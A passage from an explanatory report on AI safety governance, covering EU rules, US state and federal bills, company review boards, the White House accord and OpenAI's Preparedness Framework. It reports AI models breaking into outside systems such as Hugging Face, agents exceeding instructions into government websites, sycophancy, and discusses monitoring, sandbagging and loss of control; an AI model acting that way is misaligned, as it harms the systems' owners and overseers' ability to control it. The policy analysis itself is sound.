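- harmful manipulation, which concerns the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour.

The first draft, in November 2024, had six headings. During the negotiations, the drafters dropped large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research as separate headings. This shortened the compulsory list but did not change the legal definition behind it.

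Besides the four compulsory risks, a company that has signed the Code must list other risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include harm to democratic processes and risks from false content. To compile the list, the company considers what it knows about the model and similar ones, including past incidents, and anything the AI Office or its scientific advisers have told it. It then checks each risk against the three conditions in the Act and considers features that make a harm worse, such as how fast it would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. The company must analyse the risks that pass, along with the compulsory four.

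The procedure can cover all the subjects in Recital 110, but a developer must always analyse the four compulsory ones, such as cyber offence, even if it considers them irrelevant to its model. It may decide that another subject, such as false medical answers, is not a systemic risk, provided that it went through the steps and can explain its reasoning. The same developer would have to pay for the extra tests if it decided that the subject was a systemic risk.

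Signatories must describe how they identified risks, and what they found, in a model report to the AI Office, which gives some protection against self-serving conclusions. An official who finds no serious consideration of false content in ten such reports can ask why. But the official would be challenging a judgement the company has already made, whereas a missing cyber test would be a plain breach of the Code.

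### The AI Office and the scientific panel

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, regulates general-purpose models, while national regulators oversee most other AI products. Its tasks include monitoring whether developers comply, developing ways to test models, encouraging codes of practice, and handling complaints from businesses that build on a model. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which the AI Office exercises in practice, began on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties. In the intervening year, the Office could discuss compliance with a company but could not fine it.

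The European Commission can now require a developer to hand over documents. If these are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model using its own staff or independent experts it appoints. The EU AI Act allows it to request access through the interface that customers use or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". If the evaluation reveals a serious problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

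A scientific panel advises the AI Office. Its members are experts who must be independent of any AI provider. They help develop evaluation methods and advise on which models pose systemic risk. They can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer when they need it for their work. The panel can issue a qualified alert, a reasoned written warning that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. An alert allows the Commission, acting through the Office, to use its investigative powers but does not oblige it to act against the company.

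The panel applies the Act, so it can send alerts about risks beyond the four that the Code requires developers to examine. For example, it could send an alert if it had evidence that one model was giving millions of people the same false account of an election, even if the developer had examined only those four risks. The panel would need facts about a particular model, because a general worry that chatbots are making the public worse informed would not be concrete enough.

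### State laws in America

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, defines danger much more narrowly. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyber-attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

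The definition requires both a minimum level of harm and a particular kind of conduct. A model that gave thousands of patients the wrong dose could kill far more than 50 people without meeting it, because giving a wrong answer isn't one of the three kinds of conduct and the deaths would probably not count as a single incident. The poisoned coding model from the invented charter is a closer case. If criminals used its faulty password checks to rob a bank of $2 billion, the damage would exceed the threshold, but people would have carried out the attack, and the model would only have written bad code months earlier. The hospital campaign would meet none of the definition's requirements.

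SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. This category does not cover lies a model tells customers.

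California assigns no state body to test the models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Much of the review therefore means comparing a company's conduct with its published promises.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. The state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that must, by law, assess these developers and publish annual reports. The law has the office supervise companies' safety practices but does not give it a laboratory for testing models.

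Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first state law to require annual independent third-party audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The findings will depend on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework will look at the dangers listed there, and may not check whether the framework omitted any.

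Two California bills on AI auditing differ in whether they specify the risks to be checked. The spring 2025 version of SB 813 would have private organisations certify AI models under plans approved by the state. Each plan had to address cybersecurity threats; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; "malign persuasion" (also covered in Europe); and models that act autonomously or escape. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with a state agency and follow rules on conduct and independence. It did not list dangers for them to check, so an auditor could follow all of its rules and still conduct a very narrow audit.

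### H.R. 9363 and the testing centre

CAISI has existed since 2023 without formal authorization from Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who leads several of the House's AI bills, wants to write it into law. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he argued that it is "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported the idea but wanted the centre to concentrate on standards.

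Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. The centre has already had three other names. The main text before the House Science Committee was the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June. The centre would measure the risks of AI systems, including risks to national and economic security. It would also make voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate their systems. The text names cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as examples of what these evaluations could cover.

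The bill also lists seven threats to the systems themselves: data leakage, jailbreaks, tampering with a model, attacks through its supply chain, malicious code hidden in model files, hidden instructions in the material a model reads, and outsiders copying a model by querying it repeatedly. The list does not mention training data, though an outsider's poisoning of that data might well count as tampering or a supply chain attack. It has no category for false output, sycophancy or damage to public knowledge.

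The centre could still cover those subjects under more general clauses. It would support standards for the "security and reliability" of AI systems, and it could evaluate any potential flaw that results from them and "any relevant artificial intelligence system" its director chose. A director who thought false medical answers were important could probably have the centre study them, but a successor could end that work. The statute would leave decisions about these subjects with the executive, which already makes them.

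The bill does not define its most important term, "covered artificial intelligence system". Officials would have 180 days after enactment to publish a definition. An earlier draft, the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), dated 16 June, used the term "covered frontier system" and required the centre's director and the responsible Commerce Department official to define it by capabilities and requirements. The later text, produced within six days, gives the director of national intelligence, the White House science office and the federal cybersecurity agency a role in the definition. It also ties the definition to systems "with national or economic security implications", which shifts the emphasis from how advanced a system is to whether it matters for security.

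The revised bill also removed a duty to publish the centre's standards and guidelines. Under both versions, the director "may" publish an evaluation but does not have to, so CAISSI's sudden silence in 2026 would have been legal under this bill. Congress would still have received an annual report on the centre's budget, priorities and staffing gaps, and the director could have sent assessments directly to the National Security Council.

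The centre would have no regulatory or enforcement powers. No government, federal or local, could use information that a company gave the centre to regulate the company's related activity, and the centre could not publish the information without the company's consent. These protections give developers a reason to cooperate with a body that cannot compel them. But if the centre found a serious fault through a voluntary test, a state regulator could not act until it had found the fault independently.

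The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. According to the House Science Committee, members added standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and assessments of trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously. The last addition concerns a possible route to loss of control, which the June text did not name. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed an amendment to add child safety assessments but withdrew it. The committee covered authentic content in a separate bill that would direct NIST to support research on detecting AI-generated material and tracing its origin, so NIST's work on deceptive images and recordings would fall outside the testing centre's remit.

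Funding may limit the centre more than the bill's wording does. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice what Congress allowed for 2026, and the centre would expire five years after enactment. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew that amendment and another to lift the bill's cap of 15 specialist hires. Members agreed to settle the numbers later.

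Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had offered a wider list of subjects in April in the U.S. House's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). His centre would study reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety, and could develop ways to measure the accuracy of AI systems. Accuracy is close to truthfulness, so staff would have a much better reason to test for false answers. But the bill provides only that the centre's activities "may include" this work, and it forbids any reading that would make companies share data. It authorizes $10 million for a single year, and Obernolte's narrower bill would fund the centre better.

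### The American AI Security Act

A rival approach would make review compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers of covered models to give the NSA access before first release and again before deploying substantially modified versions. Developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could extend it once by another 30.

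The reviews would examine whether a model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. H.R. 9363 has a longer list of subjects, which also includes nuclear threats and attacks on the AI systems themselves. NSA staff who received information about a model's training might notice signs of poisoning, but their stated task would be to find out how the model could help an attacker. Loss of control is not a separate subject of the reviews either. Gottheimer said the next Congress could take up accountability for rogue AI agents.

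The NSA's power over those few subjects would be far greater than the testing centre's. A developer could generally deploy a model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but it could go ahead without doing so if the government failed to finish the process on time. An understaffed agency could therefore let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline, and a company would have some reason to make its submission long and hard to read.

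Gottheimer has objected to voluntary testing since Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), released that day, he called the order a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth". He has also argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. He has a point about clearances, since nobody can check a model against classified attack methods without access to them. But Liu's objection to the June order, that no outside expert could catch the NSA's mistakes, would matter more under this bill, because a mistake could delay a product for weeks or lead to its release with official approval.

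An earlier U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, would impose stricter penalties. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and ban anyone from deploying an advanced system whose developer had not complied. Violators would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation.

### Federal audits and the fate of state laws

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would require them to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. It would set national rules but, like Illinois, rely on private reviewers.

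The bill's original text would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A broader discussion draft in June would have blocked state laws on how companies build models, for three years. Trahan's office said this would cover a California law requiring summaries of training data and parts of another on watermarking AI content. Neither law deals mainly with catastrophe. A federal statute with a narrow list of dangers could therefore have removed, without replacing, state rules that help outsiders find out what data a model was trained on or whether a picture is real.

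On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Someone would have to decide which laws are stronger, and lawyers could argue either way about a state law that covers many more harms than the federal law but requires only a short annual statement about each. The new version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

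None of these bills has become law. The bills the House Science Committee approved, including H.R. 9363, had not reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte said members might combine them for a vote in December. The American AI Security Act was still before the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees in November. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

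## Company boards, trusts and internal review groups

No federal statute yet specifies how American developers must organise their safety reviews, so companies mostly decide this for themselves. A board of directors can create a committee by resolution, write its charter and later abolish it. Managers can set up a group of employees with even less formality.

Some terms are harder for management to change than others. A company's founding documents can give an outside body the right to elect directors, and managers cannot remove that right on their own. A regulator can impose conditions when a company needs its consent, for example to restructure. A company can drop a public commitment if it accepts the embarrassment, although a regulator may sue if the company misled customers about keeping it.

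### Five design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes five choices that help determine whether a board will work: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. A press release about a new safety committee can leave out most of these details. The paper defines an ethics board as any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, which describes most of the bodies in this section. It focuses mainly on accidents and misuse that threaten many people's lives.

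Schuett and colleagues considered making the review board responsible for advising the directors, overseeing releases and research publications, helping with risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles, and hearing from whistleblowers. The choice of responsibilities affects which dangers the board is likely to notice. Checking whether staff followed company policy will reveal breaches of that policy, whereas members who help with a risk assessment can compare it with a wider list of hazards and point out what is missing. Schuett and colleagues thought that companies' own practices might have blind spots for diffuse risks, and elsewhere gave threats to "epistemic security", or epistemic harm, as an example. They also noted that if the board helps with assessments, other teams may take less care because they expect it to catch their mistakes.

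An ethics board can be part of the company or a separate legal entity. Employees on an internal board know whom to ask for information and can get it easily. But senior management can disband the board, and members who oppose a profitable product risk their jobs. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, but the board still cannot physically stop a release, and the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breaking the contract. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, is external. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts with the board's members.

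Disputes over membership can end a board before it does any work. In 2019 Google closed an external advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. Members can also resign in protest, as nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at the taser maker Axon did in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Axon's board had only two official meetings a year, which would be far too few for a body that had to judge each new AI model before release.

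Voting and meeting rules can limit what a board does. If a decision needs a very large majority, the board tends to do nothing, and if only the company can call a special meeting, the board may not learn of an emergency until it is over. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board.

A board also needs money and information, and the company is the obvious source of both. Meta's board had an annual budget of $20 million, which the company provided several years in advance so that it could not threaten to cut the budget over a particular ruling. Information is harder to secure, because managers can delay a document or bury the important page in a long one without refusing a request. Schuett and colleagues therefore advised boards to check what management tells them against what they hear from internal auditors, outside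 assessors and trusted employees.

None of the five choices specifically covers which harms the body reviews. A company could settle its board's powers, membership, voting rules and budget without saying whether false medical advice is part of the board's job. The members would then have to decide that themselves, or management would decide it by choosing what to send them.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

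OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee would make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's processes and safeguards. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and of preparedness, the team that tests for catastrophic risks. With these members, the committee would have had little trouble getting information, but it would also have been advising the board on decisions that some of them had made.

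In September 2024, after the 90 days, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June, stayed on. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer listed as members.

The committee's new powers included delaying a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It was to exercise that power "along with the full board", so it is unclear whether the committee could delay a model if the other directors disagreed. Company leaders would brief it on the tests for each major release, and it would receive regular reports on models already in use. It would also approve the company's safety framework, which gave it some influence over which dangers staff looked for.

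The next change came from state attorneys general, who supervise charities. OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it restructured so that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company called OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, may balance a public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, reviewed the plan for a year. Kathy Jennings of Delaware announced on 28 October 2025 that she would not object, and published the commitments she had obtained. Rob Bonta of California obtained similar commitments in a memorandum of understanding.

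Jennings's conditions on safety and oversight included the following:

- The committee remains part of the nonprofit's board and oversees safety and security in model development and deployment across OpenAI.
- It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board and not on the for-profit company's board, but can attend that board's meetings and receives the safety information its directors receive.
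- When the for-profit company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the for-profit company's board.
- OpenAI gives the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

The committee's power to halt a release that the thresholds would allow matters most for its remit. OpenAI's safety framework sets thresholds for a short list of dangers, mainly weapons, cyber-attacks and AI that improves itself. If the committee could act only when a model crossed one of them, its remit would be no wider than that list. Under Jennings's terms, the committee could hold back a model because it flattered users into bad medical decisions, if its members considered this a safety matter. OpenAI withdrew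 an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. But the terms do not require the committee to look for such problems, and its members may never see evidence of them if managers brief them only on the framework's categories.

The conditions mention halting a release but not a training run. The committee could argue that stopping a run is one way to reduce a risk, and that its oversight explicitly covers development. Management could reply that an attorney general who wanted the committee to control training would have put that in the conditions.

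Since the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He attends the for-profit company's board as a non-voting observer, so he and Kolter are the two separate directors that Jennings required. Taylor chairs both boards, which makes them easier to coordinate, but the nonprofit's board is supposed to supervise the company's.

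Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's committee, can question the company's technical staff in detail. He is also a senior technical adviser at CAISI, where he will take no part in model evaluations or in anything that concerns OpenAI, to avoid a conflict of interest. The government has therefore lost his help with the centre's main work.

### The Safety Advisory Group and the decisions of 2026

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of employees and works for management. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework for safety, the group examined a model's test results and safeguards and recommended what to do. The chief executive, or someone he chose, then made the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee could review that decision and ask for reports, and the full board could reverse the decision. A model could therefore be released without a vote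 by the committee, unless its members chose to intervene.

Both bodies depend on the employees who run the tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a dispute over whether those employees still had their own team. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Jennings's conditions protect the committee's powers and its chair's access to information but do not guarantee that any particular team will exist to produce that information.

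The division of authority became important in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI repeatedly slowed its own work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. It said that internal tests and expert assessments had "led us to conclude" this the night before, but did not identify who "us" was.

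Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its training environments, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had also stopped its models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, and assessed projects individually before letting them resume.

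Altman publicly explained the slowdown by saying "We always said we would take action" if capabilities were getting ahead of safety (AFP, *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, 2026). AFP added that the company's internal rules required stronger safeguards before work on Astra could resume. If so, part of the decision followed from a policy that the committee was supposed to approve, although management would still have applied it.

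Staff can make some of these decisions within half an hour. OpenAI's monitoring system scans the activity of the company's most capable models and alerts the safety, security and research teams to likely violations of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A committee of part-time directors could not work at that speed, but it could decide whether 30 minutes is the right limit and check whether staff keep to it when a pause would be expensive.

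In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites. On 28 September it announced a delay to another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised concerns about the model, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

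These accounts suggest that management made the decisions. The chief executive and a senior manager explained them, and none of the announcements mentions the Safety and Security Committee ordering a pause or blocking the model. The committee may still have pressed for the decisions or approved them in private. Managers who pause a training run on their own authority can restart it when they are satisfied, but they would presumably need the committee's agreement if it had ordered the pause. The attorneys general could ask OpenAI who made the decisions, but the public has no right to be told, because Jennings's published conditions do not require the committee to announce its decisions.

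### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, wrote an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, into its founding documents. The trust can appoint a majority of the company's directors. According to CNA, it also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks and effects on society. CNA reported in October 2026 that Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, had become a trustee. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

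According to Anthropic's September 2023 announcement, the trust holds a special class of shares whose only real value is the right to elect directors. The number of seats it fills grew in stages. Trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The company must also notify them of certain actions that could significantly change its business. But a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case the experiment fails. Investors with that majority could also use it to weaken the trust if the trustees became too strict.

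Anthropic's trust cannot block the release of a model. If the trustees thought a new version of Claude was steering users towards one side of political questions, they could tell the company's leaders, because effects on society are among the subjects they advise on. If the leaders disagreed, the trustees could appoint directors who shared their concern. Those directors could eventually overrule or replace the chief executive, but by then millions of people might have used the model for months.

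Anthropic's executives make the decisions about individual models. The company rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards were good enough. They informed the board and the trust of these decisions. The board had to approve changes to the policy and consult the trust about them, but the trust had no veto.

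OpenAI's committee has more power over a single release than Anthropic's trust does, and can use it quickly. The trust has more influence over who runs the company, which affects many decisions that no review body will see. A company could have both a committee and a trust. Neither would help much with false answers or manipulation unless its members asked for evidence of them, because the staff who prepare the briefings work mainly from the safety framework.

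### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind has relied on internal committees. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues described its Institutional Review Committee, which oversaw the company's human rights policy and had helped decide how to release AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. By 2025 the company described two other bodies. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research and products against Google's AI principles, and the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

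Google's safety framework of February 2025 named both councils among the bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reached a warning level. It introduced them with the words "such as", so it did not commit Google to using either one. Google has not published a charter for either council, so outsiders cannot tell how the councils vote, when managers must consult them, or whether managers may overrule them.

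Meta's Oversight Board is the best documented of all these bodies. Its charter and bylaws are public and include details such as a majority vote of the members present and three-year terms that the board can renew twice. The board also deals with false and misleading content, which most AI safety bodies leave out. But its binding power covers what people post on Facebook and Instagram, so it could order Meta to restore a post about vaccines but not to hold back a model that gives wrong advice about them. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 relied on senior managers to review models, and Meta has not published a charter for a separate group with power over releases.

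Microsoft's Aether Committee advises the company's leaders on the challenges and opportunities of AI. It had 20 members in the count Schuett and colleagues used. It regularly invites engineers to its working groups, which should help it hear about problems that have not reached management. Its role is advisory, and Microsoft has not published a charter for it. The board oversees AI through its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which has a public charter but must divide its time among several large subjects.

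xAI has disclosed the least. Its risk management framework of August 2025 provided for "risk owners", individual employees responsible for particular risks, and did not set up a board committee or review group with terms of its own. Naming one person makes it clear whom to blame when something goes wrong, but that person reports to the managers whose product is under review. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, so any board committee on its models would presumably consist of directors who also oversee a rocket business.

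### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Companies with such different arrangements agreed on a common outline in the White House accord of September 2026. The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but not Microsoft. The document describes four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release.
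2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external reviewers, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Including monitoring during training is useful because a rule that applied only at release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test. Mascellino linked the accord's clause on unintended hacking by models to recent disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

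The accord names only cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking as dangers. It leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, tampering with training data, false or flattering answers, and the manipulation of public opinion. A company could add any of these, because the accord introduces its list with "areas like". A company could also treat a model that lies to its users as a failure of alignment, which the controls are supposed to monitor. But the internal team, the auditor and the board committee all check whether the existing controls work, not whether the company chose the right dangers to control. Illinois's audits have the same gap.

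The main objection to the accord is that it binds nobody. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an article in Homeland Security Newswire, made this case drawing on its writer's work with CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord's key sentence begins "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The writer argued that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", since nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards.

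The accord is slightly firmer than this criticism suggests, because it also states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. But it sets no deadline for forming a committee and no penalty for failing to form one. Republic World's description, that companies "must" implement the layers, is stronger than the wording they signed.

Experts disagreed on how much to expect from the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. His colleague Robin Jia doubted it was wise to put so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Both spoke to the Associated Press, whose article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* also noted that companies were already taking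 some of the accord's steps or had promised them before. OpenAI, for instance, already had a board committee and was working with outside evaluators, while xAI would have to start almost from scratch.

Not all of the companies' existing bodies fit the outline. OpenAI's committee belongs to the board of the foundation, which controls the company that makes the models, and would probably count. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so the trust could not serve as the board committee, although the directors it appoints could sit on one.

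The signatories agreed to deadlines under the accord on 3 December 2026, when their representatives met members of the Super Intelligence Force. CNA reported the terms from a White House statement. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance with the accord.

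The deadlines partly answer the objection about vague wording, since a company either has an auditor on 31 December or does not. The promise about the board committee is still weak, because a company that misses the date can say it aimed to meet it. The terms in the White House statement also do not require a company to publish its auditor's name, the questions it asked, or the findings.

The timetable is also tight. A company that had no auditor on 3 December had four weeks to choose one and agree on a contract, including what the auditor may see and publish. The summer pilot by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI took three weeks. An auditor who starts in January could finish a review of that length before the board committee meets, but would have little time to check whether the company had fixed any problems. Some committees may therefore have little information at their first meeting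 beyond management's own account of its controls.

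## How a danger qualifies for review

A company's safety framework largely determines which dangers its review bodies examine. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, receives test results for the categories listed in the company's Preparedness Framework. The group can discuss other dangers, but the framework does not require anyone to send the group evidence about them.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies from companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. All of them use capability thresholds, but each company sets thresholds only for the categories of danger it has selected.

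### A review at OpenAI, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, starts with a checklist for choosing categories. OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category, which it tests for before each major release, only if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
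- Severe: the harm could include the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

Three categories passed the checklist and became Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability that fails the checklist can still become a Research Category if it might contribute to severe harm. OpenAI named five of these: nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (performing differently in a safety test than in real use). OpenAI promises to study them and develop tests for them. Research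 Categories alone do not block a release, but some can lead OpenAI to require stronger safeguards for a model that has already crossed a threshold in a Tracked Category.

The second step is to set thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical when it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. One way to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. For self-improvement, one sign of Critical is that the model produces a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

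Before the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Under the current text, it can release a High model once it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

Third, OpenAI tests the model. Each automated test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get it to do. The biology tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out.

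The framework covers only models with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address, so OpenAI has to estimate a model's abilities before testing them, and that estimate can be wrong. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Monitoring is separate from the framework's tests, but OpenAI relied on the same kind of estimate to decide which models to monitor. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs, which gives OpenAI a reason to limit it to models it already considers dangerous.

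Fourth, the Safety Advisory Group compares the results with the thresholds. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed one, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. The group considers the scores, but they do not determine its judgement. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and it then gathered more evidence. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. Astra was the first model to receive that rating.

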